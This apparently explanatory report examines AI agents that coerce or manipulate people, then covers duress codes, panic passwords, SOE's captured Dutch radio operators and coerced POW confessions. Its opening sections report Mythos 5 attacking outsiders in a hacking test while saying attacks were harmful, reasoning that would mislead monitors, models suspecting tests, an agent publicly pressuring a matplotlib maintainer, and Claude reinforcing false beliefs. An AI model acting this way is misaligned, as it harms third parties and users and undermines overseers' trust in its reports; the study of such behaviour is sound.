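Experts disagree about how much the AISI incident shows. The institute had deliberately left internet access open and turned off the developers' filters against hacking. Some prompts also contained an error that made the challenge seem impossible to solve within the rules. In Scientific American's *AI agents went rogue again*, Melanie Mitchell, a professor at the Santa Fe Institute, says, "You ask an AI system to hack, and it hacks." Marius Hobbhahn, who runs the AI safety organisation Apollo Research, takes the incident more seriously. He points out that similar behaviour keeps appearing in models from several companies, even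 though they have enormous financial reasons to prevent it.

Mitchell's explanation fits the malicious code better than it fits the fake supporters. Nobody had told the model to deceive anyone, and in some runs it went out of bounds even though it had the instructions it needed to solve the challenge properly. But nobody had told it to leave outsiders alone either. An employer who gives an agent a hard task, broad access and vague limits unintentionally creates some of the same conditions.

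During the incident, Mythos 5 referred to the people it was targeting as "personas", so perhaps it took them for characters in the exercise. Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* by replaying the task in a simulation. They stopped it just before the attack and edited the model's summary of its own earlier work, inserting up to 16 pieces of information that suggested or stated that the maintainer was a real person outside the exercise. Then they either let the model continue or asked it about the situation. With about four additions, the model usually answered that an attack would do harm and was out of scope. Yet when they let it continue with all 16, it attacked in every run they observed. When they also added a section telling it not to attack, it still attacked in 3 of 25 runs.

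The replays suggest that a manager who suspects an agent of pressuring staff may learn little by asking it, because what the model said about attacking was so different from what it did. Five of the other six models in the comparison also frequently attacked in situations where, if asked, they said it would harm real people. Maya's questions may have revealed more because they were about particular facts of a finished job, while the questions put to these models were about whether a planned action was acceptable.

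Reading the model's reasoning might not settle the matter either. In one common example, Mythos 5 inferred that the maintainer was an AI agent because the project contained a file of instructions for an AI coding assistant, though many human programmers keep such files. Someone who checked the log would find a confident explanation of why no real person was at risk. Järviniemi and colleagues note that Anthropic's monitoring would probably have missed a similar incident for this reason.

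To check whether the incident was a fluke, the same team ran eight models through 100 simulated hacking challenges. Mythos 5 tried to deliver malicious code to an outsider in 60% of runs, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra in 32%, and Claude Opus 4.8 in 8%. Before releasing Mythos 5, Anthropic had rated its behaviour as roughly comparable to that of Opus 4.8. The true gap between the two may be smaller, since Opus 4.8 often ran out of room to continue. Even so, a company that relies on a developer's general rating could misjudge how the model will behave.

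Later Claude models did far better, with 0.3% for Mythos 5.1 and none for Opus 5.5. However, they also suspected much more often that they were in a test of their alignment (whether they behave as their developers intend) than Mythos 5, which raised that possibility in only 2% of runs. Models may suspect this more often than they write. Graves describes an Anthropic tool that partly translates a model's internal activity into words, and its output suggested that two earlier Claude models believed they were being tested more often than they said. The improvement may be real, but the researchers say they cannot confidently credit it to better alignment.

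The other incident happened outside any test. An agent running on OpenClaw, software that gives AI agents broad permissions for personal use, proposed a change to matplotlib, a widely used charting library. When a human maintainer rejected the change, the agent published a personal attack on him, which Lynch and colleagues describe as an attempt to coerce him into reversing the decision. Such an attack probably doesn't amount to duress, because a maintainer can go on refusing. Outsiders also can't easily judge how much of it is the agent's own doing, since the person who runs an agent writes its instructions.

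The matplotlib agent's attack was public, so anyone could learn of it. A threat in a private chat might never become known, so the lack of a confirmed case is only weak evidence that none has occurred.

### Persuasion without threats

An agent at the freight company could get its way without threatening anyone. The warden experiment, in which models with hidden goals often steered users' decisions, is direct evidence that current models can do this. But the researchers assigned the models' goals, and the participants only had to make their own decisions. The backup engineer also has to convince a manager who may ask awkward questions. Some people would probably drop the request at that point, and the experiment did not measure how many.

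Mitchell and colleagues review research on overreliance that helps explain why a messenger might not ask those awkward questions first. People are more likely to agree with an AI system's decision if they see it before forming their own. Some users treat fluent writing, or the mere presence of citations, as a sign of accuracy. Experienced programmers who supervise coding agents tend to assume that an agent will follow its plan. Models that flatter their users endorse what those users say more often than human judges of the same situations do, and people trust these models more than blunter ones.

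These effects can occur even if the AI system has no scheme of its own. The operator could be very sure about the backups mainly because the agent explained them well. Graves worries about a similar problem in intelligence agencies and considers it more serious than blackmail. An agent that summarises reports for an analyst decides what to leave out before the analyst starts thinking about them. A decision-maker may then treat the analyst's conclusion as if it came straight from the evidence.

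The main evidence from ordinary use comes from *Who's in Charge?* (Sharma, McCain and colleagues, 2026), a study of 1.5 million conversations between consumers and Claude during one week in December 2025. The study used AI models to identify conversations that could distort a user's beliefs, value judgements or actions, so that no researcher had to read them. The most common severe problem was the potential to distort beliefs, found in 0.076% of conversations, or about one in 1,300. In these conversations, Claude tended to agree emphatically with something the user already suspected, and the user built on its agreement, while Claude seldom made things up.

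Users seemed to like these conversations. In a separate set that users had rated, conversations with moderate or severe potential for distortion got a higher share of positive ratings than average. The researchers then tested whether a standard part of Claude's training would discourage distorting answers. They wrote 360 prompts designed to invite such answers, had Claude write 32 responses to each, and chose among the responses using a preference model, which scores answers during training. Choosing by its scores did not much change how common the distorting answers were. A developer that trains its models to please users should not expect the problem to disappear by itself.

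These findings bear more on the dispatcher, who chats with the agent every night, than on the engineer. The potential for distortion was greater where users were attached to the AI, depended on it, or treated it as an authority. Users in those conversations also seemed to have acted on the distortion more often. The study can't show whether attachment led to distortion or the other way round. About 8% of conversations on relationships and lifestyle had at least moderate potential for distortion, compared with under 1% of those about software, so a company that reviewed only technical chats with its agent would probably overlook the dispatcher.

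### People who sent what a chatbot wrote

Some of Claude's users asked it what to say in a courtship, a break-up or a job application, appeared to pass on the answer word for word, and came back for the next one. Complete scripts like these were the most common way Claude had the potential to distort someone's actions. Some of the romantic advice specified how many hours to wait before replying.

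Sharma and colleagues found signs that users had acted against their own values in 0.018% of conversations, or about 270 of the 1.5 million. In one group of about 50 cases, Claude had drafted or coached messages that users then sent to romantic interests, former partners and relatives. Many of the users immediately regretted it. The study paraphrases their reactions with phrases such as "it wasn't me" and "I should have listened to my own intuition".

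Nobody forced these people to send anything, and they had asked for the drafts. The messages served the senders' own purposes, at least as they saw them at the time, and carried no demand from Claude, so these cases are very different from that of the threatened operator. But the messages would have passed the checks that most recipients might think of, because the right person sent them willingly, even though they did not express what that person thought. Some senders would have given a different answer if the recipient had asked again an hour later.

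In 0.048% of conversations, the study found signs that people had come to believe something false. These people were less likely to change their minds. In one group of about 50 cases, users had adopted elaborate theories about surveillance, fraud, or AI consciousness and corporate abuse. Some of them sent confrontational messages, wrote documents or prepared public announcements, and most said they still believed the theories rather than expressing regret.

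A person who publishes a manifesto on behalf of a supposedly conscious chatbot is acting as its spokesperson, and some people in this group may have been about to do so. But the study pools the cases, so it does not link particular beliefs to particular announcements. It also does not show that Claude asked anyone to speak for it. Because Claude mostly reinforced what users already suspected, an overseer who received such a manifesto would have trouble telling whether the chatbot or the user had started it.

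The base rate of pressure is unknown, but the rate of regretted actions can serve as a very rough substitute. Suppose that 0.018% of relayed requests came from people who would later disown them. A check that caught 90% of these requests and wrongly flagged 5% of the rest would raise about 300 false alarms for every genuine case it caught. The real rate at a workplace could be quite different, especially where staff spend all day with an agent that stands to gain from their requests. Consumer chats about relationships are a poor guide to the rate in such workplaces.

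The researchers think their figures are probably a lower bound. They examined each conversation separately, so they would not have counted a user who sent a message, later regretted it and never mentioned it to Claude. They would also have missed someone like the backup engineer, who sends a false report in good faith and never finds out it was false.

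## Duress codes and safe signals

The blackmailed operator could warn her manager if she had a way to do it without the agent noticing. Two designs are common. A duress code is a word, password or gesture that she and the manager agree on in advance and that she uses only when someone is forcing her. A safe signal is a mark she puts in every normal message, so its absence alerts the manager.

A duress code is a signal that a person gives only under duress. Many burglar alarms have one, a second code that switches the alarm off as the everyday code does but also silently reports a hostage situation. A safe signal is one that a person normally gives but leaves out under duress. British-trained radio operators in occupied Europe used safe signals during the Second World War. They put agreed deliberate errors, called security checks, into every message, and left them out if the enemy captured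 them and made them transmit.

Duress codes and safe signals fail in opposite ways when someone forgets them. A frightened operator who has probably never used her duress code could easily forget it, and the manager would miss a real case because her message looked normal. With a safe signal, she only has to leave out the usual mark, but colleagues who forget it on a busy night raise false alarms. Suppose the staff send 10,000 messages a year, 10 of them under duress, and forget the mark in one normal message in 100. The manager will see about 100 false alarms and at most 10 real ones. With a duress code that staff typed by accident once in 10,000 messages, he would see about one false alarm, but he would miss five of the ten real cases if half the people under threat forgot the code or didn't dare to use it.

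Managers forget too. If nobody has used a duress phrase for three years, the person who finally receives it may take it for an odd remark. A missing mark is even easier to overlook, and a manager who has seen the mark in several hundred messages will probably stop looking for it.

Anyone who can read the operator's old messages may also be able to work out the safe signal from what those messages have in common. If they all end with the same phrase, a blackmailer can insist that the next one does too. The signal therefore has to follow a rule that is hard to guess from examples, which also makes it harder to use.

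### What a coercer can do

A well-informed coercer could defeat many duress codes that seem secure. In *Panic Passwords* (2008), Clark and Hengartner describe a model with a sender, a receiver and a coercer who tries to control what the sender transmits. A panic password is a duress code that the sender types when logging in. Clark and Hengartner assume that the receiver, which can be a person or a computer, is not working with the coercer.

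The receiver can respond to a panic password either in a way that the sender and coercer can't observe, such as calling the police or discarding a vote, or in a way that both can see, such as lowering the withdrawal limit or showing a message that the server is down. Visible responses are risky because a coercer who knows that the server only "goes down" after a panic password will know that the sender has just typed one.

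Clark and Hengartner make four assumptions about the coercer:

1. The system is public. The coercer knows how the scheme works and lacks only the passwords.
2. The coercer can watch the sender type, or make her reveal a password and type it himself.
3. The coercer can repeat the attack. Unless something prevents it, he can make her log in again with a different password.
4. The coercer can randomise. He can make her write down the passwords she knows and choose the order himself, so that she can't steer him towards a panic password.

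Not every coercer will do all of this, but a scheme that is safe only against careless coercers is a poor one.

### Two passwords and a lockout

Suppose an intruder forces an employee to let him into an office building. Her panic code is her normal entry code with the last two digits swapped, a scheme that fails for the one code in ten whose last two digits are the same. Both codes open the door, but the panic code also alerts the police. The intruder can't tell which code she types, and making her type both would guarantee an alert. His best method is to make her write down both codes and pick one himself, which avoids the alarm half the time. Clark and Hengartner think the remaining risk of arrest is probably enough to deter such intruders.

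The intruder fails if he sets off a single alarm, but other coercers need to succeed only once, and two passwords are almost useless against them. In another of Clark and Hengartner's examples, a robber forces a customer to withdraw money from a cash machine, which issues marked banknotes if she enters her panic PIN. The robber can't recognise marked notes on the spot, so he makes her withdraw money twice, using a different PIN each time, and one of the two bundles is sure to be unmarked.

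A lockout can prevent this. In Clark and Hengartner's variant, the bank locks the account whenever someone uses two different valid PINs within a set period, and keeps it locked for longer than the robber can wait. The lock must not depend on which PIN came first. If the panic PIN alone triggered it, the robber could check whether the customer had obeyed him and threaten to hurt her if the account locked.

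Even with the lockout, the robber can pick one PIN at random and get clean money half the time. He does better if he knows that the victim withdrew money by herself an hour ago. She must have used her real PIN then, so if the account locks now, she has entered the panic PIN.

Lockouts don't help much against a coercer who can wait. An employer who wants to control how an employee votes online can try again when the account unlocks, or can make her lock it so often that she never votes. The night-shift operator is more like this employee than like the bank customer, because she works beside the source of the pressure every evening.

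### One real password among many

The coercer's odds get worse as the number of panic passwords grows. Suppose the sender has one real password and k panic passwords. The coercer makes her write down all k + 1 and picks one without being able to tell them apart. Each is equally likely to be the real one, so the chance that he has picked it is

1 / (k + 1).

That is 1/2 with one panic password, 1/5 with four and 1/10 with nine. If he can try m different passwords from the list, the chance that the real one is among them rises to m / (k + 1), reaching 1 when he has tried them all. Each extra try makes an intruder more likely to set off an alarm, but it helps an employer who wants one valid vote, so nine panic passwords would not stop him for long. Few people could remember ten passwords anyway.

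Clark and Hengartner therefore suggest giving the sender a rule instead of a list. Under the simplest rule, anything except the real password is a panic password, so she can invent new ones for as long as the coercer keeps asking. But every typing mistake also sets off an alarm, and she doesn't notice the mistake because the screen looks the same either way.

A better rule leaves plenty of invalid passwords close to the valid ones, so that a typing mistake usually produces an error message. In one of their designs, the real password is a sequence of five dictionary words. Any other five dictionary words are a panic password, and anything else is invalid. A standard list of 25,000 words allows about 10²² combinations. Most typing mistakes turn a word into a non-word, though someone who types "form" for "from" would still raise an alarm. The sender can also fill a page with combinations and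 leave out the real one without the coercer being able to tell. The 1/(k + 1) formula no longer applies, because it holds only if he can force her to include the real password.

The schemes compare as follows:

| Scheme | If the coercer keeps asking for new passwords | Chance that one random pick is real | Typing mistake |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two passwords | He gets a genuine login by the second try | 1/2 | Usually an error message |
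| Two passwords with lockout | The account locks | 1/2 | Usually an error message |
| k panic passwords, no lockout | He gets a genuine login within k + 1 tries | 1/(k + 1) | Usually an error message |
| Anything but the real password | She never runs out | Close to zero | Always a silent alarm |
| Five dictionary words | She never runs out | Close to zero | Usually an error message |

Some American government agencies use a scheme somewhere between these, according to Clark and Hengartner. Staff type a password followed by a PIN, and entering the right password with a wrong PIN raises the alarm. Mistyping one digit of the PIN triggers a false alarm, and an employee who raises the alarm deliberately has to reveal the genuine password.

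A coercer can get around all of these schemes by making the sender give him the answers he needs to reset her password. For serious uses, Clark and Hengartner see no alternative to having people set and reset their passwords in a controlled place, such as a bank branch, where nobody can coerce them.

Panic passwords can also discourage bribery. Someone who buys a vote can't tell whether the seller used a panic password and made the vote worthless. Similarly, anyone who bribed the freight company's contractor to send a request couldn't tell whether he had also raised the alarm. But the contractor would have to be willing to raise it, and his padded invoice gives him a reason not to.

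### When an administrator helps the coercer

Companies can't always assume that the person receiving a duress signal is honest, since a coercer may have recruited or threatened some of the people who run the login system. An administrator who can open the password file might be able to look up whether a colleague has sent an alarm. *Duress Detection for Authentication Attacks Against Multiple Administrators* (Stefanov and Atallah, 2010) describes a system designed for this situation. It requires that accidental alarms be rare and that the attacker be unable to tell which victims are cooperating, even when he has several victims and some of them are.

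Harsha and Atallah, in *Duress Authentication via Partially Homomorphic Encryption* (2019), explain how users send a duress alarm and propose a new way to store it. Each user has an ordinary password and a keyword assigned from a list, such as a list of birds. Entering any other bird on the list sends the alarm, and entering a word that isn't on the list produces an error. The names on the list differ by many letters, so a typo seldom turns one into another.

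For each user, the system keeps a secret number r in encrypted form. The encryption allows the system to multiply numbers without decrypting them, and at every login it makes the following update:

new r = old r × (keyword typed / keyword assigned).

If the keywords match, the fraction is 1 and r stays the same. If they don't match, r changes, and later normal logins won't change it back, because they only multiply it by 1. An administrator inspecting the file can't tell that this has happened, because the encrypted record looks different after every login. Only the holder of the decryption key can compare r with its original value. Harsha and Atallah would ideally give this key to an outside body, such as the police or an alarm company.

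This protects the sender from disloyal administrators, but nothing happens until the outside body checks the number. An operator could send the alarm correctly at night and still wait until Monday for someone to read it.

### Designs that few people have used

The US Federal Trade Commission's *Report on Emergency Technology for Use with ATMs* (2010), written at Congress's request, shows how little practical experience there is with emergency PINs, which would silently call the police. The commission found that no bank had ever installed the technology at any of the country's roughly 400,000 cash machines. An inventor who had patented a version in 1998 offered banks in Kansas a free trial, but they declined. The commission had no data to estimate the benefits. It thought that emergency PINs might not prevent much crime and might sometimes put customers in greater danger.

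In the best-known version, the customer types her PIN backwards. This doesn't work for PINs such as 2222 and 4334, so the inventor added special rules that turn them into 3333 and 3443. A customer with such a PIN would have to remember her rule while being robbed.

Timing is another problem. An emergency PIN doesn't help a customer if the robber arrives after she has typed her normal one, and the commission could not find out how often this happens. Similarly, a panic password would not help the operator if she logged in at the start of her shift and the threat came five hours later. She would need a code she could put in the message itself.

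There seems to be some demand for duress passwords. *The Password You Hope You Never Use* (2025) surveyed 281 people about where they would be useful. Respondents pointed to critical institutions, where a successful attack could have severe consequences, and to personal accounts such as online banking. The survey measured opinion, so it can't show whether frightened people would remember a duress password or use it correctly.

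### The captured Dutch radio operators

The best evidence about safe signals comes from the occupied Netherlands, where two British organisations received the same kind of warning and reacted differently. The Special Operations Executive (SOE) organised sabotage and resistance, and MI6 gathered intelligence. TracesOfWar's *England game* describes in detail what happened to their agents.

In November 1941, SOE parachuted the radio operator Huub Lauwers into the Netherlands. The Germans arrested him in The Hague on 6 March 1942. His training allowed him, if captured, to start transmitting for the enemy after a while, which might keep him alive, as long as he left out his security check to alert London. His check was a spelling mistake in every sixteenth letter, or in a multiple such as the thirty-second. He falsely told the Germans that it was typing "step" or "stip" instead of "stop".

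Lauwers first sent three messages he had encoded before his arrest, which still contained the check. On 19 March he sent the first message the Germans had given him and left out the check. MI6, which received SOE's radio traffic at the time, noticed the omission and told SOE. Although Lauwers had included the check in all 17 messages he sent before his arrest, Charles Blizard, the head of SOE's Dutch section, put the omission down to poor equipment, nerves, forgetfulness or atmospheric interference.

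London postponed the arrival of the next agent but went ahead with a supply drop. Lauwers took this to mean London had understood and was deceiving the Germans. On the night of 27 March, SOE dropped an agent, Nol Baatsen, and a German informer was waiting for him. Lauwers then refused to transmit. He resumed only after Hermann Giskes, the German officer in charge, repeated a promise that the captured men would not be executed.

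For months Lauwers sent messages containing only the false check. By his own account, he also put the letters "cau" and "ght" into routine signals and hid "worked with Jerry" in the meaningless letters at the beginning and end of messages. The decoding staff probably ignored those meaningless letters. Nobody can confirm these extra warnings, because the British burned the telegrams after the war. The evidence for the missing checks is better, since a later head of the Dutch section acknowledged them in 1945.

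SOE made a worse mistake with another operator, Han Jordaan, whom the Germans captured in May 1942. The Germans sent a message on his radio without his security check. London replied that he should teach another operator how to use security checks and not forget his own. The Germans now knew that he had withheld his check, and he had little choice but to give it to them.

The Germans had arrested an MI6 operator, Willem van der Reyden, a few weeks before Lauwers. He too left out his check when they made him transmit, but in his case MI6 broke contact. In October 1942 the Germans tried again with the radio of another MI6 man, Peter Niermeyer. Their first message lacked the check, and MI6 broke contact again.

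SOE may have found it harder than the other organisation to give up a radio link, because it was trying to build a secret army of more than a thousand saboteurs. Still, the German services tried the same trick on both, and the missing check stopped the trick only where the receiver acted on the omission.

The Germans worked hard to make their messages believable. When SOE ordered an attack on a radio station at Kootwijk, the Germans staged one with blank ammunition and reported that it had failed. SOE awarded a medal to the attack's supposed leader, who was in prison. When SOE asked for agents to come back and report in person, the Germans replied that the agents could not be spared or had died.

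In August 1943 two prisoners, Pieter Dourlein and Ben Ubbink, escaped. Giskes immediately used a captured radio to discredit them by telling London that they were now working for Germany. The two men reached Switzerland in November and reported that the whole organisation was in German hands. A Dutch colonel in London believed them, but his British counterpart did not, and SOE arrested both men when they arrived in February 1944.

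*Mission not accomplished* (Judd, 2002) reports that the Germans captured more than 50 secret agents and killed most of them. The historian Loe de Jong put the total death toll at 130. The Royal Air Force lost 12 aircraft and 83 men on flights to the Netherlands. Giskes ended the operation on 1 April 1944 with a mocking, unencrypted message to SOE.

### Why London carried on

Most historians blame incompetence. TracesOfWar lists many small failures that together made the missing checks easy to dismiss. Weak transmitters garbled messages, and a check might be a single wrong letter. SOE had little faith in its checks and judged messages mainly by their content, which the Germans had made convincing. Its staff investigated each missing check separately, so nobody examined the pattern.

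The pattern across messages would have been much more informative than any single message. A standard estimate of the chance of something that has not happened in 17 tries is 1 in 19. If Lauwers had about that chance of forgetting his check in any one message, the chance of his forgetting it twice in a row was about 1 in 360, and three times in a row about 1 in 6,900. The true odds were less extreme because a faulty radio or bad weather could spoil several messages together, but Blizard's explanation still became less believable with every message.

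Leo Marks, who ran SOE's codes, later claimed to have noticed another clue in the Dutch messages, which never contained coding errors, unlike those from every other country. Agents encoding messages in hiding made mistakes that German cryptographers working at a desk seldom made. Marks also said that he reported his suspicions and that his superior told him not to discuss them.

Judd, reviewing the official history by M. R. D. Foot, emphasises the wish to believe anything but the worst, poor training and growing pressure for results. Van der Mandele suggests that psychologists would speak of "tunnel vision" rather than stupidity, and notes that other SOE sections also missed signs that the enemy controlled their radios. In France, too, captured operators often left out their security checks and London kept up radio contact.

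According to a rival theory, London knew and deliberately sacrificed its people to mislead Germany. Lauwers believed this for the rest of his life. Wolters (2003), in *Dossier Nordpol*, offers an alternative to the usual explanation, and TracesOfWar counts him among those who suspect foul play. The writer Pieter Hans Hoets proposed that the operation was meant to draw attention away from Normandy to Calais. The burned telegrams and closed archives have made such theories harder to dispel.

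The evidence against the theory is strong. The Allies did not choose Normandy until 1943, a year after the operation began. SOE had no authority to run such deceptions, which were a different committee's responsibility. Britain would also have gained nothing by continuing to send aircraft and people after the Germans had rounded up the whole network. Hoets withdrew his theory after talking to Foot. If London did know, then Lauwers's safe signal worked and London chose to abandon him.

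### False alarms from duress codes

Blizard's excuses were plausible, because people do forget their checks, and a receiver who treats every omission as a sign of capture will abandon some loyal operators. Alarm companies have a similar problem with the opposite design. According to the False Alarm Reduction Association's *FARA Positions Manual* (2019), duress codes and panic buttons without proper safeguards cause "a high incidence of false alarms". The association, whose members mostly work for public agencies that deal with false alarms, gives no rate for duress codes. The Federal Trade Commission also could not determine how many false alarms emergency PINs would cause.

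A false duress alarm is hard to correct because it is silent. A homeowner who enters the duress code by mistake sees the system switch off as usual and doesn't know that armed police may be coming. Hamilton Police, in Canada, report that many people find out only when they are fined. The Louisville police guide *Appropriate Use of Duress Hold up and Panic Alarms* warns that officers may respond with lights and sirens, and that a needless alarm can endanger them, the user and the public.

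In its manual, the False Alarm Reduction Association recommends reserving duress codes for people with an extreme need and training them properly. It also recommends that alarm companies phone the site before requesting police, though elsewhere it exempts duress and hold-up alarms from its standard procedure of making at least two verification calls. If the alarm is real, the owner may have to answer with the attacker listening, and will probably say that everything is fine. A company that does phone therefore needs a second code for the call, such as an innocent question with one agreed answer for "safe" and another for "in danger".

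### Covert hand signals

The evidence about covert gestures is mostly anecdotal. In 1968 North Korea captured the USS *Pueblo* and held its crew for 11 months. When their captors posed them for propaganda photographs, some sailors extended their middle fingers. They didn't need to agree on a code, because Americans would recognise the gesture. Jeremiah Denton, an American prisoner in North Vietnam, similarly blinked a word in Morse code during a television broadcast.

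Such stories can't show how well gestures work in general, because people remember the signals that somebody noticed, and there is no count of those that viewers missed or captors punished. The *Pueblo* signal also depended on the captors not knowing what it meant, so it would fail under Clark and Hengartner's first assumption, that the coercer knows the system. A distress gesture taught to the public has the same weakness, because coercers can learn it too. Gestures are also useless in text messages, so the operator could use one only if her manager insisted on seeing her.

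### What a code needs

Any code works only if the sender knows that something is wrong, so the backup engineer could not use one, and the dispatcher probably could not either. The absence of an alarm therefore gives the manager some evidence against duress but almost none against manipulation.

The sender and receiver also need a secret the coercer doesn't know. Lauwers protected his by having a believable false check ready, but Jordaan lost his because London mentioned it on a channel the Germans were reading. The operator and her manager should therefore agree on their code in person and keep it out of email and staff handbooks, especially if an AI system handles the company's messages. If she leaves out a safe signal, he should never remind her to include it.

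Finally, it helps if the receiver has decided beforehand how to respond to an alarm. MI6's response was simple, but a manager can't cut off an employee each time she forgets a phrase. He needs a response that causes little enough disruption to use after every alarm and that looks normal to anyone watching. He could answer that he needs half an hour to find the right form, leave the agent's network access as it is, and phone the storage provider about the backups. If the alarm is false, he loses half an hour.

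## Reading statements made in captivity

If the operator and her manager never agreed on a code, he still has the message itself, and he may feel that it doesn't sound like her. Intelligence analysts have long worked from this kind of evidence. Captors make prisoners sign confessions, write home and speak on camera, and many prisoners have arranged no signal beforehand. Analysts look mainly for five cues, which might appear at the freight company like this:

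| Cue | Possible example | What the manager must already know |
|---|---|---|
| Unusual language | The operator writes "restore connectivity" instead of "turn it back on" | How she writes when she is tired and in a hurry |
| The captor's phrases | She repeats wording from the agent's reports | How often she does so anyway |
| Deliberate errors | She gets the storage provider's name wrong | Whether she knows the name and often makes such slips |
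| Content that doesn't fit | She explains network traffic that her screen doesn't show, or defends a rule she has always disliked | What she can see and what she believes |
| Body language | On a video call she looks down and speaks in a flat voice | How she looks on other night shifts |

These cues mean little without an earlier sample of the person's behaviour. Suppose the operator uses the phrase "business continuity" in one of every 200 ordinary messages, and the agent would use it in one of every ten messages it dictated to her. The phrase is then 20 times as likely in a dictated message. If a colleague already uses it in one of every ten messages, the manager learns nothing from seeing it in his messages. Even the operator's use of it is weak evidence if dictation is rare. If the agent dictates 10 of every 10,000 messages she sends, the phrase raises the chance that it dictated a given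 message from 0.1% to about 2%.

### The germ-warfare confessions

*On 'modified human agents'*, a history of Cold War neuroscience, recounts that in 1952 the US Marine colonel Frank Schwable and 35 other captured American airmen publicly confessed to waging germ warfare against North Korea. *Time* reported that Chinese propagandists also distributed films and tape recordings of confessions late in the Korean War. The confessions were false, but they were long and specific, and the airmen delivered them in their own voices. Many Americans concluded that the captors had found a way to take over a person's mind, and called it brainwashing.

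In *Communist Attempts to Elicit False Confessions from Air Force Prisoners of War* (1957), the social scientist Albert Biderman found that interrogators relied on methods that police and inquisitors had used for centuries. The interrogators isolated prisoners, controlled what they could see and hear, exhausted them, threatened them, granted occasional favours, acted as if they were all-powerful, humiliated them and enforced trivial rules. Biderman drew on long interviews with the 235 Air Force men whom the Chinese returned after the war. About half of them had faced attempts to extort a false confession, and at least one other airman had died during such an attempt.

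Violence was neither necessary nor very effective. Attempts to beat a confession out of a man were especially likely to fail completely. Forcing him to stand or sit at attention, in one extreme case day and night for a week, had advantages for the interrogators. The pain seemed to come from his own body, so he used up his will fighting himself. He could also truthfully say after his release that nobody had laid a hand on him, so an overseer who asked only about beatings would have been misled.

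The interrogators had to break a prisoner's resistance and also teach him what to confess, which they seldom told him directly. He had to guess the accusation, build a story from largely irrelevant events in his own life, and make it agree with stories that other prisoners were inventing separately. Some men who seemed to be resisting had failed to work out what their captors wanted, and one man's interrogators kept trying for two years.

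Most of the cues in the table can fail on a confession obtained like this. It contains real memories and the prisoner's own vocabulary, because he did much of the writing. Its rich detail is not evidence that it is true. The remaining cue is the captor's ideology. The Chinese interrogators wanted remorse and political conversion as well as admissions, and Biderman thought the resulting ranting probably made the confessions less useful as propaganda. North Korean interrogators simply demanded the false statement they wanted and got it faster.

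Biderman also drew up a scale of possible responses, from complete resistance to complete compliance. Near the middle, a prisoner writes a confession with such obvious contradictions that his captors reject it. Closer to compliance, another hides a message to outsiders in a confession that the captors accept. The scale mixes observed and theoretical behaviour and gives no counts, so it can't show how many airmen hid messages. Every case of persistent pressure produced a mixture of compliance and resistance. It may therefore be too crude for an overseer to ask whether a statement is free or forced, since a messenger can resist and comply within the same statement.

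Some prisoners in Korea mocked their captors openly. Time's *Collaboration in Korea* quotes one soldier's confession from a later book by Biderman: "I am sincerely sorry my hostile attitude had to be pointed out to me." The interrogators apparently missed the joke, though it is clear to an English speaker.

Readers at home were not much better at judging the serious confessions. According to the same review, the Communists' greatest propaganda success was with Americans who quickly believed the worst of their own soldiers. Time later recalled that a court of inquiry cleared Schwable, but that his career was over. The detailed account of how the interrogators worked came only from men who got home. In *Captivity Lore and Behavior in Captivity*, Biderman warned that these men were a very biased sample, because only about half of the prisoners had survived. Few of the survivors had seriously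 considered before their capture that it might happen, so they were unlikely to have prepared signals.

### Denton's blinking

The North Vietnamese shot down the American naval pilot Jeremiah Denton in July 1965. On 2 May 1966 they had a Japanese reporter interview him for television, and he blinked the word "torture" in Morse code while he talked. He looked thin and haggard but said he received adequate food, clothing and medical care. When asked about the war, he defied his captors' instructions and said he supported his government, whatever its position.

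Someone who read only a transcript would have been misled about how Denton's captors treated him. His loyalty to his government might even have suggested that he was speaking freely. An analyst needed the film and a knowledge of Morse, but hardly needed an earlier sample of Denton's blinking, because he was very unlikely to have spelled "torture" by chance. The word takes 15 long or short signals. If long and short blinks came at random and equally often, a given run of 15 would spell it about once in 33,000 times, and requiring the right pauses between letters would make a chance match even rarer.

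According to the National Archives' *Scenes From Hell*, US naval intelligence reviewed the film, and the message was the first clear confirmation it received that the North Vietnamese were torturing American prisoners. The account doesn't say when the message was discovered, so we can't tell from it how quickly analysts would notice such a signal. The analysts also already knew that Denton was a prisoner, and learning how he was treated is different from picking out one coerced speaker among thousands of free ones.

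Some of Denton's worst torture came after the interview, as revenge for his spoken answers, the Press Herald reported in his obituary. He suspected that his captors didn't learn about the blinking until 1974, after his release.

People who search hard for hidden signals also find ones that nobody sent. An official report, quoted by a commenter in jefficator's forum thread *Jeremiah Denton blinked Morse Code as a POW. Who figured that out?* (2016), describes a June 1992 photograph of a field near a prison in Southeast Asia. One outside consultant was 100% confident that "GX 2527" was marked in the field, and the digits matched a missing serviceman's identification number. Six analysts examined the image and agreed that nobody had made the marks on purpose. The analysts could have been wrong, but the consultant's certainty wasn't enough to show that the marks were a signal.

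Someone who looks for enough oddities in a message will probably find one by chance. Suppose an analyst checks the operator's message for 50 different oddities, each with a 2% chance of appearing in a normal message. If the oddities are independent, about 64% of normal messages will contain at least one. The manager should therefore decide which oddities would worry him before he reads the operator's message.

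### The crew of the Pueblo

North Korea seized the intelligence ship USS *Pueblo* on 23 January 1968 and broadcast a confession in the name of its captain, Lloyd Bucher, the next day. The New York Times' *Text of Purported Confession and Pentagon's Reply* (1968) shows why American officials rejected it immediately. The confession calls Bucher's crime "entirely indelible", refers to "patrol crafts" and says the Central Intelligence Agency offered the crew "a lot of dollars". The Pentagon said the style and wording were unmistakable evidence that no American had written it. The Pentagon also disputed the main charge, that the ship had entered North Korean waters, by citing the position the crew had reported. North Korea's own radar had put the ship within a mile of that position.

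The CIA made a more thorough comparison for *A Psychological and Political Analysis of Commander Bucher's Statements* (1968), which it finished within a week of the capture. Its analysts read Bucher's fitness reports, security checks and medical records, interviewed his previous commanding officer and listened to the tape. They concluded that he would not have composed the statement voluntarily or signed it under slight pressure. Technical analysis suggested that the voice was probably his but that someone had spliced the tape repeatedly.

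Later accounts show that the analysts were right when they wrote that Bucher cared so much about his men that he was unusually vulnerable to threats against them. Cox (2019), in *The Release of the Crew of USS Pueblo (AGER-2), 23 December 1968*, reports that he held out for 36 hours, then gave in when the North Koreans put a gun to the head of his youngest crewman and threatened to shoot the crew one by one. He had earlier refused to sign with a pistol at his own head, according to Time's *The Pueblo*. The analysts also suggested that he might have signed some document without realising its significance, but he knew quite well what he was signing.

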